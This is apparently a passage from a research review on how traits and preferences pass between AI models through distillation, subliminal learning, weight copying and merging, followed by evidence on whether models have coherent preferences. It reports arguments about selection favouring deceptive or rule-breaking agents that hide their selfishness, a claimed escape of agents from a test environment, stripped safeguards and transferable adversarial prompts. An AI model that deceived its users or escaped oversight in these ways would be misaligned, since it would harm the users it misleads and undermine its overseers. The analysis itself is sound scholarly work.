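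*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests this directly over many steps. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to copy three of the teacher's outputs that had no connection with digits. Over 100 runs, the student still read digits with 55 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The gradients for imitation and for reading digits were almost at right angles, but their overlap was positive in 78 per cent of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student still copied the three outputs as well as before.

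### How far the theorem explains language models

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because the teacher there had the student's weights and a different prompt, and had taken no gradient step. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt such as "You love cats" has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. When they removed this vector while the teacher was writing, the numbers it wrote passed on almost none of the preference. When they left the vector in place, students acquired a similar one, and cancelling it removed more than half of the behaviour. A small change to the weights can have the same effect as such a vector, so the prompted teacher may be close to the case in the theorem.

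This account also explains why some traits are not passed on. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the vector directly to the original model did not make it prefer the animal, and the student did not pick up any of those four preferences. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, so a student built from a different model picks up little of the trait from the teacher's numbers.

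Other results fit the theorem less well. It covers ordinary gradient steps on all of a network's weights, yet Blank and colleagues found no transfer of preferences in three language models when they trained all the weights. Transfer required both low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, and an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. These findings limit the theorem's practical importance but do not contradict it, because it guarantees the direction of a change and not that the change is large enough to notice.

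Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and call the effect a fragile by-product of this training method. In their experiments, it was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it largely disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the strong results with GPT-4.1 have the same cause.

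Evaluations at the end of training can also mislead. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that traits often rise sharply and then fade during training, and that numbers generated by a teacher with no preference can still shift a student's favourites.

### Distillation beside the imitation of success

In Schlag's model, an imitator sees another person's option and its payoff, whereas a student model in distillation sees only the teacher's outputs. If the teacher picks a strictly dominated option 5 per cent of the time, training moves the student's probability for that option towards 5 per cent, whether it started higher or lower. Distillation therefore copies bad behaviour as readily as good, unless someone chooses the teacher by its results or removes its poor answers before training.

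Distillation also differs from direct copying in fidelity. A firm that copies a route gets the whole route at once, and any copying error is obvious. A student model approaches the teacher's probabilities gradually, and it can match them on every training prompt but differ on others, as the linear student with weights of 1 and 1 does.

Another assumption in the models of imitation is that a member can copy one option from another member without copying the rest of its behaviour. A firm can adopt the northern road without adopting its neighbour's bookkeeping. In distillation, the copied behaviour shares parameters with other behaviours, so training on one can change the others. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained Qwen students only on numbers, but those with politician-loving teachers became less likely to refuse questions about politicians. With animal-loving teachers, the proportion of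 answers that simply named an animal, as requested, fell from about 99 to 50 per cent.

### Whether consistency is inherited

A student that matches its teacher on every possible choice has the same preference cycles, if any. Real training data cover only some choices, so the student's other choices depend on how it generalises.

Suppose a teacher prefers A to B and B to C, each with log-odds of 1, and the training data contain only these two comparisons. If the student stores one number per option and takes the difference between numbers, it will prefer A to C with log-odds of 2, as a consistent teacher would. If it has a separate parameter for each pair, training won't change its choice between A and C. A student of this kind that began by preferring C to A will end up with cyclic preferences, even though the teacher is consistent and the student matches it on both comparisons in the data.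 Copying the teacher's weights would have preserved all three preferences.

Learning from several teachers can give a student cyclic preferences even when the data cover every pair. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that sends each question to the teacher for its subject. If three teachers hold the rankings from Condorcet's paradox and each grades a different pair, the student can learn a cycle even though each teacher's preferences are coherent.

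The choice of loss matters when the student is too simple to coordinate its choices. For example, a teacher might plan all-metric and all-inch workshops equally often, and mix the two systems only 1 per cent of the time. A simple student might have to choose drawings and tools independently, with the same probability of metric for each. The standard loss is lowest when that probability is one half, so the student mixes the systems half the time. The reversed loss penalises mixtures heavily because the teacher rarely produces them, so the student almost always chooses the same system and mixes the two in only about 2 per cent of cases. A language model can see its earlier choice when both are in the same text, so this problem should mainly affect students with little capacity.

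None of the experiments above directly tests whether consistency passes from teacher to student. A direct test would leave some comparisons out of the training data and then count cycles in both models. The closest evidence is mixed. Blank and colleagues mention that a student with a subliminally learned preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, so the preference holds when the question is reversed. But Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in about 98 per cent of answers under that prompt and about 1 per cent under Qwen's usual prompt.

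## Copying of weights and techniques between developers

A developer that wants all of another model's behaviour can copy the weight file instead of distilling the model. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and can be downloaded in minutes over a fast connection. Free copying is common between developers once one of them has published its weights, though it is unusual within a training run.

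### What developers copy

Weight files are one of three things that developers take from each other:

| What passes on | How faithful the copy is | What the recipient still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Exact | Nothing, unless it wants to fine-tune the model |
| Outputs, used as training data | Partial | Train a student model |
| Technique, through papers, code or staff | Only the method | Build and train its own model |

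Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts copying either weights or techniques as inheritance, because new models resemble old ones even if developers reuse only an architecture or a dataset. But copying weights can preserve traits that copying techniques does not. Suppose a training method produces a model with coherent preferences half the time, by luck. Developers who copy a coherent model's weights all get coherent models, while those who copy only its training method get them half the time.

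Techniques can take much longer to spread than weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described GRPO in a paper in February 2024, but the method became popular only after R1, a model the company trained with it, attracted wide attention in January 2025.

According to the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September 2026 that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview, an American model, had seemed too dangerous for general release. The five months show how quickly a rival caught up, but not whether it did so through its own research, published techniques or another model's outputs.

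### Family trees

Hugging Face is the largest public library of models, and its records often show which model another was derived from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the records of 1.86 million models to draw family trees. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 146 descendants over five generations. The IBM model has 18 children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest compressed by storing the weights less precisely. Two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children. Some other lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

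Models in the same family resemble each other more than randomly chosen pairs do. Laufer and colleagues measured this resemblance from labels and documentation, such as a model's licence, languages and intended task. They did not compare weights or behaviour. They also found that siblings are more alike than parent and child, the reverse of what random mutation would produce.

Suppose a fraction m of a model's children change a certain trait, always to the same new value. A parent and child then match with probability 1 − m, and two siblings match with probability (1 − m)² + m², so siblings are more alike than parent and child only if m is above one half. If 70 per cent of children change, for example, siblings match 58 per cent of the time, and parent and child 30 per cent. The greater similarity between siblings therefore probably comes from traits that most children in a family change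 in the same way. Some of it may be due to record-keeping, since siblings share a tag that names their parent, and the parent lacks that tag.

Laufer and colleagues found that 15 per cent of about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models had different licences. Among the 20 most common licences, they found 140 pairs where changes in one direction outnumbered changes in the other. A single ordering of the licences, running roughly from restrictive to permissive, matched the more common direction in 132 of these pairs. Some child models took a more permissive licence than their parent's terms seem to allow. Over the generations, models also tended to support fewer languages, with a strong shift towards English. A child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

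Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends respond to pressure from the market and from developers' habits. That may be right, but the trends are not evidence of selection between models. Suppose every model has ten children, and one child in seven takes a more permissive licence than its parent. Permissive licences would become more common in each generation even though no model has more children than another. In the Price equation, this belongs to the term for changes in the members themselves. Evidence of selection would have to show that models with permissive licences have more children.

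### Working out who descends from whom

These trees depend on what developers report, and developers don't always report a model's parent at once. In March 2026, the American company Anysphere released a programming model called Composer 2, and later disclosed that it had built the model on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

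If the weights are available, researchers can look for the model another was fine-tuned from, its parent, by measuring distances between models' weights. Fine-tuning usually moves a model only a short way from its parent, whereas two networks that start from different random weights are far apart. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, built 25 small family trees of models and recovered every link by connecting the models so that the total distance was shortest. Distance alone doesn't show which of two linked models came first.

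Outputs give weaker evidence, but they are often all that an outsider has. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method from population genetics that compares how often gene variants occur in two populations. It treats unfinished pieces of text as genes and a model's continuations of them as variants. With 128 texts and 32 continuations of each, the method needs about 4,000 short queries per model. It grouped 111 open and 45 closed models into families that largely matched what was known about them. But similarity is the same in both directions, so this method, too, can't show which of two models was derived from the other.

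Ogawa and colleagues work out which model was trained from which by comparing the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Suppose a developer trains a base model on mathematics and then trains the resulting model on translation. The final model gives a higher probability than its parent only to the translation examples, but a higher probability than the base model to both sets. The true parent is therefore the candidate compared with which the final model has improved at exactly one task and got worse at none. The method identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time with the actual training examples and 56 per cent with similar ones, while guessing would succeed about 17 per cent of the time in most of the trees. It assumes that the investigator has every model in the tree and knows every task used in training.

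People may also lie about whether one model descends from another. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers both a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model to disguise it and a developer who falsely claims to have made another model's parent. The paper's test subtracts one model's weights from the other's and checks whether the difference accounts for what the supposed child has lost or changed.

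A model trained on a rival's outputs could appear related to the rival in a test that compares outputs, even though none of its weights came from the rival. Tracing lineage only through weight files therefore misses part of what models inherit. This inheritance also makes it harder to treat the models as independent evidence.

### Merging two lines

A weight file can also have two parents. Suppose a model has parameters (2, 5). Training on mathematics turns one copy into (2.3, 5), and training on translation turns another into (2, 4.8). Researchers call the differences from the original, (0.3, 0) and (0, −0.2), task vectors. Adding both to the original gives (2.3, 4.8), which may be good at both tasks although nobody trained it on both. But if each task depends on both parameters, one change may undo the improvement from the other.

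Merging works best between models with a recent common ancestor, because the same parameter can serve different purposes in unrelated networks. Hoy and colleagues averaged two models that had started from the same weights, and accuracy did not collapse.

In a population without merging, two useful traits in separate lineages compete until one lineage displaces the other or acquires the missing trait itself. Merging can combine them in one step, as sexual reproduction does, but the parents' test results are only a rough guide to the merged model's behaviour. Averaging every model in a large population with a random partner would halve the variance of each parameter, whereas adding both models' task vectors in full would double it.

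Merges are still much rarer than fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, and Laufer and colleagues left them out when they measured resemblance. They note that if merging became common, it could join nearly all the separate families into one network.

### Chinese weights and disputed outputs

By late 2026, some well-known American companies had built products on Chinese model weights. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, both Republicans, published a joint report about this on 20 November. They attribute it to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best American systems.

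IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers and uses Chinese models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, but DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its models, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

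The chairmen object that a company can download a model, change it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They also say that licence terms are getting stricter, with new licences requiring some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. So the original developers may be tightening their licences while people who post modified versions on Hugging Face loosen theirs.

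A second dispute concerns distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. In letters to Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026, the committees accused Chinese firms of using it to copy the abilities of American models. IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks* reports allegations that these firms generated millions of interactions through fraudulent accounts, and quotes a White House memo from that month describing "industrial-scale campaigns". The November report says that federal investigations have confirmed the use of such accounts and of proxy networks, which hide where requests come from. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax did not immediately respond when Jones asked them for comment in April.

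According to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, the committees accept that distillation can be a legitimate method, but not if it relies on fraudulent accounts, evades access controls or breaks a company's terms of service.

The chairmen propose penalties for illicit extraction and more sharing of threat information. They also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An order already excludes DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems. Rules like these change which models spread by selecting for origin instead of performance.

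Composer 2's weights descend from a Chinese model. If the accusation against Moonshot is correct, part of Composer 2's behaviour may also come from American models whose outputs were used to train that Chinese model.

### Whether this is selection in the theorem's sense

The extinction theorems require a payoff that governs how fast each option spreads. Benchmark scores, downloads and revenue are all candidates, but they rank models differently. In the records that Laufer and colleagues collected, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the one with the most models derived directly from it was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Airbnb and DoorDash use Qwen and its rivals on a large scale without adding to the developers' licence revenue. Inheritance depends on how many descendants a model leaves, which none of the three candidates measures directly.

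It is also unclear whether developers copy the best model or the most popular one. A count of a model's children doesn't show why developers chose it. Companies that test several models before choosing, as DoorDash did with models from at least six Chinese developers, can judge quality for themselves. Others may rely on Hugging Face's ranking of trending models, which probably gives popular models a larger share of attention than their share of users. That would resemble majority-following, which can let a slightly worse option take over. A public library also has the opposite effect, because developers searching the full list can find models that nobody uses yet. This kind of search can keep slightly inferior options in use.

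The theorems are also less informative when buyers want different things. A model is strictly dominated only if some other available model is better for every user, counting price, speed and the cost of switching as well as accuracy. A cheap model with mediocre answers can survive if some users care more about price than accuracy.

When developers copy a model's whole weight file, they preserve the combinations of traits that selection for coherence would have to act on. But they also copy traits that nobody examined, such as any cyclic preferences in a model that became popular for writing good code. Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a harmless or mildly harmful gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

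Copying can also use up the variation that selection acts on. If two base models have payoffs of 1 and 0.9 and each has half the users, the variance in payoffs is 0.0025. Once the better model has 99 per cent of them, the variance is about 0.0001, so by Fisher's theorem selection raises the average payoff only about a twenty-fifth as fast. Fine-tuning creates new differences quickly, but mostly in the traits that developers set out to change, and a model's descendants may all keep its weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial prompts designed for a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models. A newly discovered attack can therefore affect many copies at once.

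### Selection between models, training within them

Gradient training changes each model between copying events. The Price equation separates the effect of this training from the effect of copying. Suppose base models A and B each start with half the users, and score 60 and 50 on a test. Developers then choose their next base, and A's share rises to 60 per cent. Fine-tuning adds 4 points to the copies of A and 8 to the copies of B.

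| | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Share of users before | 50% | 50% | |
| Share of users after | 60% | 40% | |
| Score after fine-tuning | 64 | 58 | 61.6 |

Training raises the average by 5.6 points and copying by 1, for a total of 6.6. Population-based training also combines these two steps, but one program applies the same score to every network, whereas each developer here uses its own.

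Suppose that A's choices form a cycle in 30 per cent of preference tests, and B's in 10 per cent. If fine-tuning doesn't change these rates, the average rises from 20 to 22 per cent because developers favour A as the better product. Neither copying nor fine-tuning removes the cycles, since developers don't choose models for their consistency and the fine-tuning tasks don't reward it.

If either training or selection had scored consistency, the two could have worked together. One developer could have used gradient training to remove the cycles from A, then published the repaired weights for others to copy. With selection alone, developers would have had to wait for a consistent version of A to turn up, and with training alone, they would have had to repair each copy separately.

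Copying a model's weights copies its traits exactly, but those traits may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee says that a few thousand dollars' worth of computation is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's open model. A trait this easy to remove will persist only if most people who copy the model want to keep it.

### Natural selection or breeding

Hendrycks argues that competition between developers will favour undesirable AI systems even if nobody wants them. The argument starts from the premise that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants spread. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which Hendrycks defines as behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whatever the system intends. Companies and governments under pressure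 from rivals will adopt whichever agents work best. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse. Developers with less capable designs will then copy the more capable ones.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has produced many meek, obedient dogs because breeders kept aggressive ones from reproducing. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants reproduce. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich compare the process to domestication.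 They add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

They also argue that sharing improvements across lineages weakens natural selection, because descent no longer forms a tree. This seems right for whole models. But a technique that helps almost any model can spread faster if developers can adopt it without the rest of the model it came from.

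Whether competition favours safe products depends on how often users discover faults. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation became safer in a competitive market because passengers care about safety, regulators set standards and an airline that neglects safety can go bankrupt. Suppose a rule-breaking agent spreads 3 per cent faster each year than an honest one, but users who catch it breaking rules abandon it. It gains on the honest agent only if fewer than about 3 per cent of its users catch it each year. Air crashes are hard to hide, but a user may never notice an agent's small deceptions.

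A selfish system that understood how people choose models could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the trait that selection was supposed to explain. Their reply works if selfishness has to build up gradually over many generations of models. It works less well for the two-level process of training and copying, because gradient training could produce the trait in a single run, and copying would then only have to spread it.

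In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, since its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that struggle to survive. This describes training well, but it is too strong for open weights. Even without any wish to spread, a model that seems more useful in a trial than it is may win more users and leave more descendants, which inherit whatever made it seem useful.

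On the evidence from 2026, breeding is the better comparison for copying between developers, though thousands of people are doing the breeding, with different aims and incomplete records of ancestry. Darwin described a similar process, which Boudry and Friederich mention briefly. He called it "unconscious selection", in which people unintentionally change a breed by keeping the animals they like best.

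Both sides agree that AI systems would be much more dangerous if they reproduced without human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry likewise distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. In an exchange with Boudry, they argued that breeders' control will weaken as systems become more complex, because people will be able to judge them only by their outward behaviour. Boudry replied that dog breeders worked that way for thousands of years, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. One reader objected that agents running on OpenAI's models had already broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. For blind selection to start, the escaped agents would also have to copy themselves with heritable differences, and some copies would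 have to spread faster than others without people choosing which.

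## Evidence of coherent preferences in trained models

Most evidence on whether trained models have coherent preferences comes from asking language models to choose between two options, thousands of times. How orderly the answers look depends on how researchers word the choices and combine the results.

### From paired choices to a utility function

The best-known test comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by replying "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and took the share of answers favouring one outcome as the probability that the model would choose it over the other.

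They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's utility as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula gives an 84 per cent probability of preferring the first to the second, 84 per cent for the second over the third, and 98 per cent for the first over the third. Researchers can fit the utilities to some pairs and test them on pairs they left out.

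A second measure is how often a model's pairwise choices among three random outcomes form a cycle. Choosing by coin toss produces a cycle a quarter of the time. A model that follows a single ranking but picks the higher-ranked outcome only 90 per cent of the time produces one 9 per cent of the time, so cycles can reflect noisy choices as well as the lack of a consistent ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues found that preference cycles became rarer as models got larger, falling below 1 per cent in the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. A larger model's utility for a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of the prizes. In free-text answers, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities stayed much the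 same across seven languages, different wordings and different option labels.

### Option order and wording

When asked to choose between two options labelled "A" and "B", models sometimes pick "A" regardless of which option it labels. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, since a forced choice leaves no other way to express it. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predicted choices better.

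This explanation works for close choices, but some order effects are too strong for it to explain. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. In the worst cases, swapping the order of the options changed the choice more than 90 per cent of the time. For the explanation to hold, such a model would have to be indifferent between nearly all the rewards on offer.

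Wording can also create or remove a preference. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), prompts phrased as commands seemed to make models favour the first option more strongly. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* reports that GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated tasks differently in free-form answers than in a fixed format.

### When averaging creates order, and when it destroys it

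In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven moral principles at six levels of severity. Each model made one set of choices for each severity level and presentation order, giving 12 sets per model and 60 in all. In 60 per cent of the sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Only 13 per cent of the sets fitted one with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 87 per cent of cases.

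These figures are still far from random. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and choosing at random within each pair would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 416 attempts. But a model that always picked the first option could also produce a perfect ranking if the prompts listed the principles in a consistent order. Swapping the options would then reverse the ranking, and one of Grok's rankings did almost completely reverse.

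When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. These average rankings matched none of the individual sets. A small example shows how this can happen:

| | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Second set | 30% | 30% | 90% |
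| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The majority choices form a cycle in each set, and the cycles run in opposite directions, but on average A ranks above B and B above C. Wasson and colleagues ran all five models with reasoning turned off, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

Averaging consistent rankings can also produce cycles, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that this happens inside language models. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Suppose a model has one score per option plus independent, equally variable noise. If it chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent, it must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In nearly every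 case, violations of this condition were too large to be sampling error, and they remained when the wording and order were fixed.

The condition is stricter than coherence, because the Thurstonian model lets the noise differ between outcomes and so can violate the condition while keeping a consistent ranking. A cycle in the majority choices is stronger evidence of incoherence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced such a cycle when choosing whom a runaway car should kill. It picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

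Chawla and colleagues often predicted choices better by assuming that a model draws one of several rankings each time it answers. They suggest that these rankings reflect the different values of the people who wrote the training text. That may be true of moral dilemmas, but describing OLMo 3 7B's choices about city populations took about five rankings, even though only one ranking is correct. Some of the extra rankings may therefore be patterns of error.

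### Making one option better by degrees

A ranking fitted to a fixed list may not extend to new options. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. A series of seven versions passes if the rate never falls from one version to the next, so a drop from 50 to 48 per cent at any step is a failure.

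| Series that pass | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 model set-ups was 59.5 per cent. But when Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. The models could identify the better version, but their choices didn't consistently reflect this when they compared the outcome with something else.

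The pass rate has its own weakness, because a model that does not respond to the improvements at all also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly flat average curves, and with reasoning on, only 58 per cent of its series showed a statistically significant trend. Its high score may therefore come partly from insensitivity to the improvements.

### Trades, budgets and gambles

Inconsistent choices matter more if someone can profit from them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews work by Chadwick and colleagues, who constructed money pumps and Dutch books against language models. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, a model that puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain at 50 per cent should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends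 $1.10 and is certain to get back only $1.

Budget tests look for similar losses in purchases. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a consumer buys one basket for 11 when a second would have cost 8. After prices change, the consumer buys the second for 9 when the first would have cost 7. The consumer turns down the cheaper basket each time, so the two purchases show opposite preferences. A trader could buy each basket at the price the consumer turned down, for 8 + 7 = 15, and sell both to the consumer for 11 + 9 = 20.

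*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of this test for language models. The model divides 100 points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds, with different exchange rates between points and payoffs. According to Andrews, Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on a consistency index where 1 is perfect, better than people did. The two purchases above would score about 0.78.

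A model can score high on this test without much reasoning. One that always split its points equally would score 1, because it would make the same choices as someone maximising the product of the two payoffs. This is the simplest form of as-if rationality. Andrews expects tests with more goods to be harder to pass.

Gambles show a clearer difference between models. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices based on three pairs of gambles. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff, and option order barely affected them. Conversational models' correlations were below 0.5, and their choices changed with option order and with whether the prompt described gains or losses. A coherent agent can dislike risk, so it need not maximise expected payoff, but its preferences would not depend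 on the order of the options.

Other results are mixed. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that most of the nine models preferred a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, but they showed little consistent tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found few cycles in choices between investment portfolios, with transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1, but the models failed a test of whether the choice between two options stays the same when other options are available.

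Most of these tests use imaginary money, and the model loses nothing by choosing badly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) added a small stake by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found that models did no better work when offered an outcome they said they preferred than when offered one they disliked, or nothing. The models may not have believed the offers, or may already have been doing their best. Even so, a coherent ranking in a choice test is weak evidence that the ranking guides behaviour elsewhere.

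### Four explanations

At least four causes could produce whatever coherence these tests find, and each predicts a different result from a controlled comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | One model before and after all training beyond text prediction | Most of the coherence is there beforehand |
| Reward during training | One model with and without reward training, or with and without a penalty for inconsistency | Coherence rises with the reward or penalty |
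| General ability | The same weights with and without time to reason | Coherence rises with reasoning |
| Copying between models | Students of coherent and incoherent teachers, tested on choices absent from their training data | Students have cycles where their teachers do |

Ajayi and colleagues offer one comparison relevant to imitation, between GLM-4.5 after its later training and its base model, which was trained only to predict text. The finished model passed 79.5 per cent of series and the base model passed 10.1 per cent, but they were scored differently. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by the exact probabilities it gave to each answer, so even a tiny fall counted as a failure. They scored the finished model by counting 20 answers with no deliberate randomness, which hides small falls. The base model's results followed a steady trend about as closely as the finished model's,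 so the large gap may mostly reflect the scoring. Wang and colleagues had no base models to test.

The gamble experiments are evidence against simple imitation of human choices, since no leading model's choices correlated above 0.42 with those of the 360 people tested. However, human text includes textbooks that explain expected value, so a model could have learned the rule from people who don't follow it themselves.

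Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models saved after each stage of post-training. They found no systematic effect from either preference training or reinforcement learning with checkable answers. They suggest that supervised training on worked reasoning is the main source of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. This is close to the comparison needed to test the argument from selection, and it suggests that reward contributes little. However, the evidence is limited to three pairs of gambles, and reward training would have had little left to improve if the supervised stage had already made the choices nearly perfect.

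Andrews also describes results in which training made probabilities more coherent. Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and its forecasts became less exploitable although the reward didn't target consistency. Kim and colleagues reduced another kind of inconsistency by penalising it directly. Neither experiment tested preferences between outcomes. Andrews proposes penalties for inconsistent purchases and gambles but doesn't train a model with them. Andrews also describes no experiment that compares matched models trained with and without a penalty for cyclic preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that no study had run budget tests on models trained with the newer alignment objectives it discusses.

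Mazeika and colleagues trained preferences directly by fine-tuning a Llama model to match the votes of simulated citizens on each pair of outcomes. This experiment does not test the effect of rewarding consistency, because votes on separate pairs can form a cycle.

The evidence linking coherence to general ability is somewhat stronger. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between a model's score on a capability index and how often its choices between questions formed cycles. The correlation weakened to −0.60 when they excluded six models with a strong preference for one position. For work tasks, it was only −0.25 after similar filtering. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model was less coherent than the middle one.

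Turning reasoning on is a better test because it keeps the weights and training data the same. It raised the pass rate for five of the six models in the table above, by up to 33 points, although the prompts also changed. But training also produces the skill of reasoning, partly through reward, so this comparison doesn't completely separate ability from reward.

Copying has the least direct evidence. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation could explain why GPT-5.4 mini is more coherent than GPT-5.4, but they had no controlled teacher-student pair to test this.

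### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Different models often have similar preferences. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of about 0.79 between two models' rankings of question types. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities became more alike as models grew, and they suspect the reason is overlapping training text. If so, each additional model is not independent confirmation that training produces a particular set of preferences, or coherent preferences in general.

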